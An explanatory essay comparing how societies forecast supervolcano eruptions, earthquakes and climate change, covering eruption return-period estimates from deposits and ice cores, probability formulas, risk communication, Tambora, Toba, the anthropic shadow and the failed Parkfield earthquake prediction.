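# Why societies forecast and prepare poorly for rare or slow catastrophes: supervolcanoes, earthquakes and climate change compared

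## Three hazards compared: how rare, how sudden and how widespread

Very large volcanic eruptions, major earthquakes and climate change can each do more damage than ordinary emergency services can handle. Scientists have studied all three for decades and publish estimates of how likely the damage is. Societies prepare less than those estimates warrant, and the gap is wider for some hazards than for others. A common explanation is that people forecast badly when a disaster is rare or slow. Comparing the three is a way to test that explanation, because they differ in how often they strike, how fast they do harm and how far the harm spreads.

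A hazard is a dangerous event or process. *Hazard*, an entry in the vocabulary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers anything that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Risk combines the probability of a hazard with the harm it would do. That harm depends on who and what is in the way (exposure) and how easily they are harmed (vulnerability), so the page *Hazard* on the disaster-information site PreventionWeb writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) adds capacity, the skills and resources a community can call on. Because the terms are multiplied, a society that cannot influence a hazard can still reduce the risk by reducing its exposure or vulnerability.

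### Two meanings of "slow"

Rare events are centuries or millennia apart, while slow-onset events do their damage gradually. UNDRR's *Disaster* treats rarity and speed of onset separately, classifying disasters as frequent or infrequent by their probability and as sudden-onset or slow-onset by how they emerge. Its examples of sudden-onset disasters include earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, and its slow-onset examples include drought, desertification and sea-level rise.

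A super-eruption, the largest class of explosive eruption, is sudden and among the rarest natural disasters. (A supervolcano is a volcano that has produced one.) In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimate from the geological record that one occurs somewhere in the world about every 17,000 years on average. Climate change, by contrast, is already happening, and its harm builds over decades. Earthquakes are sudden and, although common worldwide, rare in any single city.

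| | Very large eruption | Major earthquake | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | About 17,000 years on average for a super-eruption; centuries to a millennium or so for the next size down | About one a year worldwide at magnitude 8 or more; often a century or several on a single fault | Does not apply: one continuing trend |
| Onset | Hours to days for the eruption; months to years for the worldwide cooling | Seconds to minutes | Decades to centuries |
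| Reach | Ash over a continent; cooling over a hemisphere or the globe | A region, though a tsunami can cross an ocean | Global, with uneven local effects |
| Length of warning | Probably days to years of unrest; no instruments have ever recorded the run-up to one this large | Nothing reliable beforehand; seconds, sometimes a minute or so, once the fault has begun to slip | Decades |
| Can people change the probability? | No, with present methods | Hardly, for large natural earthquakes | Yes, through greenhouse gas emissions |

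Climate change is partly a hazard and partly a driver of other hazards. It alters how often floods, droughts and heatwaves occur, which makes the past a worse guide to them. Researchers quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Learning from history to prepare for the next massive volcanic eruption* (2026) expect that a changing climate may also affect both the frequency and the impacts of eruptions. In *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023) call preventing an eruption "improbable" at present and regard early warning and civil protection as the last defence.

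### Measuring size

Volcanologists and seismologists both use the word "magnitude", for quite different quantities. The magnitude of an eruption, M, measures how much material came out:

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

Each whole step up the eruption magnitude scale (M) means ten times the erupted mass. An M7 eruption throws out at least 10¹⁴ kilograms, or 100 billion tonnes, and a super-eruption, at M8 or more, at least ten times that. In the record that Rougier and colleagues use, the largest eruption of the past 100,000 years was Toba in Indonesia, about 73,000 years ago, at M9.1. Many writers use the older Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which takes only whole numbers and also reflects other criteria, such as the height of the ash column. The two scales roughly agree for large eruptions, but Rougier and colleagues prefer M because a statistical model needs a continuous quantity.

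Earthquake magnitude measures the movement of a fault. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, gives the calculation in two stages. The seismic moment M₀ is the rigidity of the rock, times the area of fault that slipped, times the distance it slipped. The moment magnitude is then

Mw = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

with M₀ in newton-metres. One step up releases about 32 times the energy. Since fault area enters the formula, the length of the world's faults puts a ceiling on earthquakes: if the San Andreas Fault in California ruptured from end to end, some 1,400 kilometres with 10 metres of slip, the magnitude would be about 8.5.

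An earthquake has a single magnitude, but its intensity, the strength of shaking, varies from place to place. Damage to a building depends on the intensity where it stands. The magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake in California shook a wider area more violently than the slightly larger Nisqually earthquake in Washington State because the fault broke much closer to the surface.

### Measuring rarity

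The return period of an event is the average time between events of at least that size. The annual exceedance probability is the chance that at least one such event occurs in a given year. For rare events, each is very nearly the reciprocal of the other, so a return period of 1,000 years corresponds to a 0.1% chance each year.

Getting from a return period to the chance over some longer span takes an assumption. The usual one is a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate, whatever the time since the last one. If the return period is R years, a span of T years contains T/R events on average, and the probability that it contains none at all is exp(−T/R). The probability of at least one is what remains:

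P = 1 − exp(−T/R)

For super-eruptions, the return period R is 17,000 years. Over a century, T/R and P are both about 0.0059, or 0.6%. Rougier and colleagues give a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years for R, which corresponds to a chance of between 1.9% and 0.2% in a century.

When T equals R, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one event. So more than a third of all 17,000-year stretches would pass without a super-eruption, and about a quarter would contain two or more. A return period is an average, and the events do not come at regular intervals.

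(For frequent events the reciprocal rule and the Poisson formula part company. USGS's *100-year flood* lists a 2-year flood as having a 50% chance each year, because it defines the interval as the reciprocal of the yearly chance; the Poisson formula would give 39%. At return periods of a century or more the difference is negligible.)

Assuming a constant rate is a simplification. A fault may need time to rebuild strain after it ruptures, and a warming climate changes the rate of floods and heatwaves from one decade to the next. The assumption is easier to defend for very large eruptions worldwide over recent millennia, because the total combines eruptions from many volcanoes that erupt more or less independently.

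### Why the same number sounds different

"A 1,000-year event" means an event with a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year. Many people take it to mean that the event happens once every thousand years and that a long safe interval follows. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) says that the public hears engineers' probabilities as schedules.

In *Expressing flood likelihood* (2017), Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how the way flood likelihood is expressed affects people's judgements. They showed 243 students flood levels for an imaginary creek, labelled with return periods, yearly percentages or only the letters A, B and C. Within each group, half were told that a flood at the ten-year level had happened last year, and half that the last one was ten years ago. This makes no difference to next year's chance under the standard assumption that years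 are independent. Students who saw return periods judged a flood more likely when none had come for ten years, which the researchers call a "flood is due" effect. Those who saw only letters expected more flooding after a recent flood. Percentages produced the least distortion of either kind, and a second experiment with 803 people found the same pattern. But even the percentage group tended to overestimate the risk, according to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*.

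Rougier and colleagues also prefer the yearly probability, partly for this reason and partly for a technical one. A waiting time has no upper limit, so a small probability of a very long wait can dominate its average, and in some statistical treatments the average is infinite. The yearly probability avoids this problem because it stays between 0 and 1.

The period over which a risk is stated matters as well as the format. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments in which more people kept buying imaginary flood insurance when they read the risk over a longer period. By the formula above, a 0.1% chance each year becomes 1% over a decade, which still sounds small, and 18% over 200 years. Two hundred years may well be a sensible horizon for a city or a dam, but it is less clear that it is for a household.

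### Tambora, 1815

Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, is the reference case for an eruption with worldwide effects. Its April 1815 eruption was the largest in recorded history, but at about M7 it was a full magnitude unit below a super-eruption.

Most of the distant harm came from sulphur. *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification*, a study of how a future eruption might cool a warmer world, estimates that the eruption injected about 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. In the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, the gas turned into fine sulphate droplets that scattered sunlight back into space. Zanchettin, Modali and colleagues (2026), in *Volcano–climate interactions*, report that a sulphate layer like this lasts one to three years after a large tropical eruption. The eruption was over in days, but Europe's "year without a summer" came in 1816,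 and some countries had their famine year in 1817. Much of the damage from this sudden hazard therefore came a year or more later, long enough in principle for governments to buy and move food.

Published figures for the cooling differ mainly because they measure different things. *Healthcare Settings and Infection Prevention*, a paper on an Italian typhus epidemic of 1817, gives a drop of 0.4 to 0.7 °C in the Earth's average temperature. Wilson and colleagues give 1.9 °C for land in 1816, but *Global tree growth resilience to cold extremes following the Tambora volcanic eruption* attributes the same figure to model simulations of June alone. Land cools faster than sea. In the climate reconstruction that Wilson and colleagues analysed, large islands were 0.39 °C colder than normal in 1816, and places 1,000 kilometres inland at the same latitudes were 0.57 °C colder.

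The eruption contributed to famines in parts of Europe, India and China, but Wilson and colleagues found no sign of food shortage in Japan or Java. Estimates of the death toll run to around 100,000, but it is unclear how many of these people died far from the eruption. *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification* gives a global toll of up to 105,000, while the volcanologist Mike Cassidy, in the University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice', say experts*, says 100,000 people died in the local area alone.

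Wilson and colleagues cite climate modelling in which Tambora's eruption made Europe's cold of 1816 up to 100 times more likely. Zanchettin and colleagues regard the global cooling as a robust result but find that the atmosphere's natural variability shaped much of what happened in any one region. An unidentified volcano that erupted in 1809 had already cooled the decade.

Wilson and colleagues estimate that eruptions of Tambora's size or larger occur about 1.6 times per thousand years, which is the source of the widely quoted "one in six" chance per century. But one in six is the expected number of eruptions in a century, and the formula converts that to a probability of 15%, or nearer one in seven. Rougier and colleagues estimate a longer return period of 1,200 years for M7 eruptions, which gives 8%. By either estimate, an eruption of Tambora's size is far more likely than a super-eruption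 in the lifetime of a child born today.

### Where a society can fail

Between the evidence of a danger and protection against it lie several steps, and a society can go wrong at any of them.

1. Reading the record. Scientists have to find past events, date them and work out what they did. Nobody at the time connected the weather of the 1810s with Tambora. *Effects of the Hunga Tonga-Hunga Ha'apai Volcanic Eruption on Observations at Paranal* (2023) dates that discovery to the years after Krakatoa erupted in 1883, when the telegraph carried news of an eruption around the world.
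2. Estimating the probability. An incomplete record, or a wrong assumption about the rate, produces a wrong number.
3. Perceiving it. A correct number can still leave people believing that a flood is "due", or that they are safe because one has just happened.
4. Choosing priorities. Governments may understand a risk perfectly well and spend the money on something else.
5. Issuing warnings. Officials must decide when a sign of danger is strong enough to act on, and then reach the people concerned.
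6. Building protection. This covers everything from building rules to food reserves and emission cuts, and much of it has to be in place years before the event.

According to UNDRR's *Early warning system*, effective warning requires risk knowledge, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond, and a failure in any one of these can make the whole system fail. The longer sequence from forecasting to preparation is a little less vulnerable to a single failure, because a strong building protects its occupants even from an earthquake that the hazard map missed.

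People often say "poor forecasting" for a failure at any of these six steps, which are easy to confuse. In the University of Birmingham's article, for example, Lara Mani, a global risk researcher at Cambridge, says "we are completely underestimating the risk" from volcanoes. But she already had the published one-in-six estimate, and her main complaint was that governments put too little money into volcano preparedness. A more exact return period would do little to fix that failure of priorities.

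## Estimating how often very large eruptions occur

No instrument has ever recorded a super-eruption, so volcanologists estimate how often one occurs from the two kinds of evidence that go back far enough. Geologists can work out the erupted mass, and therefore the magnitude, from ash and pumice on land. Sulphate in polar ice gives a rough idea of how much sulphur reached the stratosphere. Researchers have used this evidence to estimate return periods for M7 eruptions of about 370 to about 2,800 years, and most of the spread comes from a few decisions about how to treat a poor record.

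### From a deposit to a magnitude

The main database of large eruptions is LaMEVE (Large Magnitude Explosive Volcanic Eruptions). It holds 1,883 eruptions from 471 volcanoes over the past 2.6 million years, according to *Evidence for volcanic forcing of Holocene cold events*. Rougier and colleagues used the 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years.

Each entry needs a date and a size. Dates come from written accounts for recent eruptions and from methods such as radiocarbon for older ones, and many are rough. Burgos, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on eruption data completeness*, looked up the earliest dated eruption of 865 volcanoes in a related database and found that 629 of the dates were listed without a margin of error. Rougier and colleagues avoid most of this problem by assuming a constant worldwide rate, so it hardly matters whether an eruption happened 40,000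 or 45,000 years ago.

The size of an eruption is harder to estimate. Geologists measure the thickness of the ash at many sites, draw contours of equal thickness and calculate the volume from them. Even with twenty or more measurements, the uncertainty is typically more than 0.3 magnitude units either way, and 0.3 units is a factor of two in mass. The largest eruptions also leave thick deposits inside the caldera, the basin that forms when the ground collapses into the emptied magma chamber. Including this material raised the estimated magnitude of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini in Greece from 7.1 to 7.3.

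Measurement errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but rounding is more troublesome. The magnitudes in LaMEVE cluster at whole numbers, and Rougier and colleagues found one cause in 163 eruptions for which the compilers had only a VEI. The compilers entered a VEI of 6 as M6.0, although it covers magnitudes from 6.0 to 6.9, and this makes large eruptions look rarer than they are.

The pile-up remained after Rougier and colleagues took those eruptions out. They speculate that volcanologists round magnitudes that are already close to a whole number, to avoid seeming too precise. This would inflate the count of eruptions "at M7 or above", because a 6.8 rounded up to 7 joins the count while a 7.2 rounded down to 7 stays in it. Rougier and colleagues therefore centred their bins on whole numbers, such as 6.5 to 7.5, so that rounding moves few eruptions between bins. In 2017 Sheldrake and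 Caricchi had used the same version of the database with bins that started at whole numbers. They estimated a return period of 420 years for M7, compared with 1,200 years for Rougier and colleagues.

### Eruptions missing from the record

The record of past eruptions is severely incomplete, even for the past thousand years, because rain washes ash away, later eruptions bury it and much of it falls in the sea. Burgos and colleagues cite an estimate that a database of eruptions of M4 or more holds fewer than half of those from before 1600 and fewer than a fifth of those from before 1100. They also note that nearly 40% of the volcanoes in the Smithsonian Institution's catalogue have no dated eruption in roughly the past 11,700 years (the Holocene). Some of these are still active. Hayli Gubbi in Ethiopia erupted in November 2025 for the first time in recorded history, and ScienceAlert reports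 that every seven to ten years a volcano with no recorded history of eruptions erupts in regions such as the Pacific, South America and Indonesia.

If eruptions occur at a constant rate and the database includes all of them, a plot of their cumulative number over time is a straight line. In LaMEVE the line flattens going back in time, which suggests that older eruptions are missing. For each size of eruption, Rougier and colleagues judged by eye where the flattening begins and excluded everything older. For most sizes this left roughly the past 2,000 years. They gave up a large part of the database because they preferred a wide margin of error to a precise estimate that was too low.

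For eruptions of M7.5 and above, Rougier and colleagues kept the full 100,000-year record, because discarding part of it would have left hardly any eruptions. The record contains only four between M7.5 and M8.5, while the trend through the other sizes implies about three times as many. They concluded that up to eight more have yet to be identified, a number they admit seems high.

Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, is sceptical of this kind of correction because random events cluster, and an analyst may mistake the long gaps between clusters for missing eruptions. Papale used the databases without correction and estimated much lower rates. The record of eruptions 80,000 years ago is unlikely to be complete, given how much is missing from the Middle Ages. But nobody has found the eight eruptions, and that number depends on the shape of the curve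 used to estimate it.

### Fitting the curve

Within each bin, the estimated rate is the number of eruptions divided by the years of good recording. To get from there to a return period for M8, Rougier and colleagues fitted one curve to all sizes at once. The yearly rate of eruptions of magnitude m or more is

λ(m) = λ × S(m)

where λ is the rate for M4.5 and above, about 0.22 a year or one every five years, and S(m) is the share of those eruptions that reach magnitude m. For S(m) they used the generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers:

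S(m) ≈ (1 + ξ(m − 4.5)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets how quickly eruptions become rarer as magnitude increases, and ξ sets whether that decline speeds up or slows down. The researchers cut the curve off at M9.3, just above the largest explosive eruption they list with a known source volcano, the Fish Canyon Tuff in Colorado (M9.2, about 28 million years ago). Moving the cut-off did not visibly change the curve below M8.5. Under the Poisson model, the probability of at least one eruption above magnitude m in a given year is 1 − exp(−λ(m)).

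The resulting return periods are 14 years for M5, 110 for M6, 1,200 for M7 and 17,000 for M8. An M6 eruption is about 8 times rarer than an M5, an M7 about 11 times rarer than an M6, and an M8 about 14 times rarer than an M7.

So the estimate for super-eruptions draws on many smaller eruptions. This is a strength if large and small eruptions have the same causes, but Rougier and colleagues say their method would be inappropriate if they do not. Papale's results give some support to the assumption of shared causes. From VEI 3 upwards, the frequency of eruptions falls with their volume along a single power law, and Papale reads this as a sign that similar processes drive all of them. The curve is of little use beyond M8. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cassidy and Mani use the same model to give a 95% range of 60,000 to 6 million years between M9 eruptions.

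### Counting sulphate layers in ice

Ice sheets preserve a more even record than land does, because snow falls every year and buries the volcanic fallout that lands with it. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, used an ice core from Dome C in East Antarctica. Most of the sulphate in the core comes from marine life, so they subtracted a running 200-year median and added up the remainder in each spike to estimate the volcanic sulphate. They also corrected for the thinning of the layers under the weight of the ice above, which reaches 73% at the bottom of the record.

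To estimate how many spikes were noise, they also counted dips below the background. They found 678 spikes above 20 milligrams per square metre and 28 dips of the same size, so about 96% of the spikes should be real eruptions. They also tested 21 spikes for the distinctive isotope signature of sulphur that has passed through the stratosphere, and found it in 18.

The cumulative count rises in a nearly straight line over 200,000 years. This is good evidence for the constant rate that the Poisson model assumes, and suggests the apparent rise in eruptions in the land record comes from better recording. The count does not rise faster at the end of either of the last two ice ages, when melting ice sheets took weight off the volcanoes beneath them. However, Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, found an increase in eruptions recorded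 in Greenland ice at the end of the last ice age, though not in Antarctic ice.

Converting sulphate to magnitude is the weak point of the method. Wolff and colleagues calibrated the conversion against four eruptions of known size, all tropical. Samalas (also called Rinjani), which erupted in Indonesia in 1257, and Tambora both have a magnitude of 7.0, but Samalas left 74.5 milligrams of sulphate per square metre at Dome C and Tambora left 53.

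Wolff and colleagues treat 50 milligrams of sulphate as the mark of an M7 eruption, but they report two different rates for eruptions of that size. The abstract gives 75 events in 200,000 years, or one every 2,700 years. The main text gives 0.78 per thousand years, or one every 1,280 years, which implies about 156 events over the same period. They also count 76 events larger than Samalas there, so the abstract's 75 probably refers to that higher threshold. They compare the 0.78 figure with the rate Rougier and colleagues derived from deposits on land, and the two are nearly the same. This agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because Wolff and colleagues relied partly on the land record to match sulphate to magnitude.

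### The rival return periods

In *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2007) applied extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to Holocene eruptions. Their full 2010 paper gives a recurrence interval of 370 years for M7 eruptions, while Siebert and colleagues (2010) give 1,000 to 2,000 years. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004) based their M8 estimate on 42 eruptions from the past 36 million years. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Global volcanism as seen in ice cores during the last glacial cycle* (2022), adds a second estimate from ice cores.

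| Size | Source | Evidence | Return period (years) | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M7 | Deligne and colleagues | Deposits, Holocene | 370 | 24% |
| M7 | Sheldrake and Caricchi | Deposits | 420 | 21% |
| M7 | Lin | Ice, more sulphur than Tambora | 434 | About 19% |
| M7 | Lin and colleagues | Ice, more sulphur than Tambora | 625 | 15% |
| M7 | Siebert and colleagues | Deposits, by VEI | 1,000–2,000 | 5–10% |
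| M7 | Rougier and colleagues | Deposits, corrected | 1,200 (680–2,100) | 8% (5–14%) |
| M7 | Wolff and colleagues | Ice, Antarctica only | 1,280 | 7.5% |
| M7 | Papale | Deposits, uncorrected, by VEI | 2,800 | 3.5% |
| M8 | Lin and colleagues | Ice, three eruptions | About 15,000 | 0.7% |
| M8 | Rougier and colleagues | Deposits, corrected | 17,000 (5,200–48,000) | 0.6% (0.2–1.9%) |
| M8 | Mason and colleagues | Deposits, 36 million years | 45,000–714,000 | 0.01–0.2% |
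| M8 | Papale | Deposits, uncorrected, by VEI | 78,000 | 0.13% |

For M7, rounding probably accounts for much of the gap between the shortest return periods and that of Rougier and colleagues. The historical record provides a rough check. At least three eruptions of the past 2,000 years have a recorded magnitude of 7.0 or more: Changbaishan, on the border of China and North Korea, in 946, and later Samalas and Tambora. The chance of three or more in 2,000 years is only about 4% at Papale's rate, but 23% at the rate of Rougier and colleagues. The 370-year figure implies about five, which is also fairly close to the record. But Samalas and Tambora are recorded at exactly 7.0, and if their true magnitude were 6.9, Papale's rate would fit better.

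For M8 eruptions, the main issue is how many old eruptions are missing from the geological record. The count of 42 in 36 million years gives a rate of 1.2 per million years. *Submillennial timescales of eruptible rhyolite magma*, a study of Aira Caldera in Japan, cites 1.4 per million years for the past 13.5 million years and 2.0 for the past 6 million, and Papale's figure for a little over 2 million years is about 13. Some of this increase may be real, since volcanic activity varies over millions of years, and some may reflect better data in the later databases. Still, we would expect a tenfold rise towards the present if erosion had removed most of the older deposits. This makes the longest return periods the least credible, but it does not establish the estimate of 17,000 years, which is better read as the middle of a range that spans a factor of nine.

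### "One in six this century"

The figure the public hears most often comes from ice cores. Lin and colleagues combined three cores from Greenland with three from Antarctica, covering 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They found 85 eruptions that left sulphate at both poles, and estimated that 69 emitted more sulphur than Tambora. They could not match the records from the two ice sheets for 8,000 of those years, so the rate is 69 eruptions in 43,000 years, or 1.6 per thousand years.

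Cassidy and Mani used this rate in their forum post and then in *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022), a comment in *Nature*. A University of Cambridge press release then gave the chance of an M7 eruption over the coming century as one in six.

Lin and colleagues did not measure magnitude, as Cassidy and Mani acknowledge in the post. A sulphur-rich M6.5 eruption can pass the Tambora threshold even when a sulphur-poor M7 eruption does not. The rate from Lin and colleagues is about twice that of Wolff and colleagues, and geography may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues place more than half of the 85 eruptions north of 40°N, and a single core in Antarctica would pick up only the very largest of those. Cassidy and Mani prefer the ice-core rate because they care about eruptions that cool the climate, and it is a sensible choice for that purpose. For eruptions defined by magnitude, one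 in six is towards the high end of the estimates, and 8% has better support.

A worse error is to treat the one-in-six figure as the chance of a super-eruption, which overstates that chance by a factor of about 25. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Mani works, keeps a list of press coverage in which the French magazine *Sciences et Avenir* reports a one-in-six chance of a "méga-éruption". Some summaries have also presented the *Nature* comment as a warning about super-eruptions.

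### Why no eruption is "overdue"

The most recent super-eruption was at Taupo in New Zealand, about 26,000 years ago. With a return period of 17,000 years, it is tempting to say that the next one is 9,000 years late. In a Poisson process this is a mistake. If s years have passed without an eruption, the chance that another t years will also pass without one is

exp(−(s + t)/R) ÷ exp(−s/R) = exp(−t/R)

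The result does not depend on s, the number of years already waited. Papale tested this on 2,550 real eruptions, from VEI 0 to VEI 8, and found that the gaps between eruptions of each size fit the pattern well. The present gap is not remarkable either, since at a return period of 17,000 years more than a fifth of gaps last 26,000 years or longer.

This result holds for the world as a whole. A single volcano has a magma supply and a history, so its chance of erupting can change over time, though seldom on a regular schedule. *A network-based approach to model volcanic repose durations* examined the pauses between eruptions at 451 volcanoes and found a heavy tail, meaning that a few pauses are enormously longer than the typical one. (Pooling busy volcanoes with sleepy ones would produce some of that tail by itself.)

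The last three caldera-forming eruptions at Yellowstone, in the western United States, were roughly 700,000 years apart, and the latest was about 630,000 years ago. Yellowstone is the volcano most often described as overdue, but even if it erupted at regular intervals, the next eruption would be some 70,000 years away. Three eruptions also give only two intervals, which are far too few to show that the timing is regular.

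The state of the magma is better evidence. Rock that is mostly crystals, with melt only in the pores between them, is too stiff to erupt, so volcanologists want to know what fraction is liquid. Molten rock conducts electricity far better than solid rock. *Yellowstone eruption* (McGuire, 2026) describes a three-dimensional map of Yellowstone's magma, based on this difference, that researchers from the US Geological Survey published in January 2025. They found the melt in several separate bodies rather than one large chamber, and think future eruptions of thick, silica-rich magma are most likely in the north-east of the caldera.

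According to *Submillennial timescales of eruptible rhyolite magma*, most studies estimate that melt makes up less than 20% of Yellowstone's magma system, and no survey anywhere has found a melt-rich body larger than 100 cubic kilometres, whereas a super-eruption needs about 400. This is only partly reassuring, because present methods may blur many small pockets of melt into one large region that looks mostly solid. The study also concludes that this kind of magma becomes eruptible less than a thousand years before it erupts, so an image taken now is a much better guide to the coming decades than to the coming millennia.

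### What Toba did

Toba, at M9.1, is the usual model for the worst case. In the 1990s several researchers proposed that the eruption had caused a volcanic winter lasting years. In 1998 Stanley Ambrose added that it might explain a human genetic bottleneck, in which perhaps only a few thousand to ten thousand people survived.

The climate half of this argument depends on an enormous eruption releasing an enormous amount of sulphur. Toba erupted more than 100 times Tambora's mass, but in a thesis pooling the available ice cores, Lin estimates that its sulphate load was only 6.3 times Tambora's and 3.3 times that of Samalas. In the Dome C core, Wolff and colleagues found that the largest layer of about the right age ranks 16th in 200,000 years. They caution that one core cannot settle the matter, because the sulphate from a single eruption varies greatly from place to place. A load several times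 Tambora's could still cause some very bad years, and climate models give different estimates of how bad.

The evidence that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out our species is now thin. At Jwalapuram in southern India, Michael Petraglia and colleagues reported in 2007 that the stone tools above the Toba ash resembled those below it. At Pinnacle Point in South Africa, excavators found microscopic Toba glass in a site that people went on using. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, conclude that India and sub-Saharan Africa fared reasonably well. Geneticists also have another explanation for a bottleneck, since small groups leaving Africa would have carried only part of its genetic diversity. Local disasters remain possible, especially near the volcano.

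### The anthropic shadow

All of these estimates assume that the past is a fair sample. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom question this in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Observers cannot find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. If some kinds of catastrophe usually wipe out everyone who might later study them, the survivors will find few in the record (the hidden part of the past is the "shadow") and will underestimate the danger.

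Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe. Let P be the true probability that it occurred in some past period, and Q the probability that it would have left no observers. Among worlds that still have observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)

If P is 20% and Q is 90%, the formula gives 2.4%, so the survivors would underestimate the probability by a factor of about eight. As Q approaches 1, this factor grows without limit.

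Critics dispute whether this is a bias, and Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it is not. The dispute is over whether our survival counts as evidence about the eruption rate. If a completely lethal kind of eruption occurs at a rate r, the probability that humanity survives for T years is exp(−rT). This probability falls as r rises, so our survival is evidence of a low rate, just as a clean record is for any ordinary hazard. The bias arises only if we take our survival as given, because every survivor then finds a record without such eruptions, whatever the rate. Philosophers have argued for decades over which treatment is right.

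The dispute matters little for super-eruptions because Q appears to be small. People lived through both Toba and Taupo. If Q is 1% and P is again 20%, the correction is less than 1%, far smaller than the uncertainties from rounding and missing deposits. The argument matters more for disasters far worse than any in the human past.

In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long humans have existed to estimate an upper bound on the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably lower. They tested whether survivorship bias could undermine this bound and judged it unlikely, partly because the bound is consistent with how long other mammal species last.

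Cassidy and Mani object to drawing reassurance from such a bound because 200,000 years of human survival is evidence about extinction, but not about the collapse of a civilisation that depends on harvests and trade. This objection doesn't depend on observer selection. Civilisation is roughly 10,000 years old, and no super-eruption has occurred in that time. With a return period of 17,000 years, the chance of having no super-eruption in those 10,000 years was about 56%.

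## Earthquake forecasts: useful long-term odds, failed predictions and wrong hazard maps

Seismologists have far more data than volcanologists. Large earthquakes are common worldwide, instruments have recorded them since the late nineteenth century, and GPS can measure the strain building up across a fault. But nobody can say when a particular fault will break. Seismologists can only give the odds over several decades, which engineers and governments use to plan.

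### Prediction and forecasting

An earthquake prediction gives a time, place and size precisely enough for people to act on it, for example by evacuating. A forecast gives a probability over a longer period. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, use "prediction" only for warnings a few days or at most weeks ahead. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) instead calls forecasts probabilistic and predictions deterministic.

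In the 1960s and 1970s the United States, China, Japan and the Soviet Union set up earthquake prediction programmes based on two ideas. The first was that a fault might give warning signs, called precursors, because the physical properties of rock change before it fractures in the laboratory. The second was that strain builds up again after each earthquake, so a stretch of a major fault that has been quiet for a long time (a seismic gap) should be among the next to break. Louis Pakiser of the USGS said that with funding, scientists would be able to predict earthquakes within five years.

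No one has yet found a reliable earthquake precursor. China's national programme detected nothing unusual before the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, which killed more than 80,000 people. Stein and his co-authors cite tests by Yan Kagan and David Jackson in which the seismic gap model did not locate future earthquakes significantly better than chance.

### Parkfield

The best chance to test prediction was at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or every 22 years on average. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast another within five years of 1988. An official panel, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, endorsed the forecast, and the USGS said with 95% confidence that the earthquake would come by the end of 1993. Researchers installed instruments around the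 fault to record it.

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, eleven years after the window closed. According to CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*, a page by California's seismic network, the forecast was right about the section of fault and the earthquake's size. But the fault broke from south-east to north-west, the opposite direction to the previous three earthquakes. A magnitude 5 foreshock had come 17 minutes before both the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, but the 2004 earthquake had no foreshock. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that sensors for strain, groundwater and electric and magnetic fields recorded nothing statistically significant beforehand.

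The window was narrow because Bakun and Lindh assumed that a nearby magnitude 5 event had set off the 1934 earthquake about ten years early. Treating that earthquake as an exception made the other intervals look very regular. With all seven earthquakes included, CISN puts the standard deviation of the intervals at 0.44 of their mean, or roughly ten years. With that much variation, a window of five years either side of the expected date would be wrong more often than right, and the 2004 earthquake would not count as late.

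Jackson and Kagan argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the 1985 prediction was worded so loosely that an earthquake had a reasonable probability of fitting it by chance. If so, even a success would have proved little. Bakun, who had helped make the forecast, and his colleagues concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. They recommended working on better estimates of where damaging shaking will occur and how strong it will be.

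### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Long-term forecasts rest on a much sturdier regularity. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that the number of earthquakes in a region falls off with magnitude in a simple way:

N = 10^(a − bM)

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more per year, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

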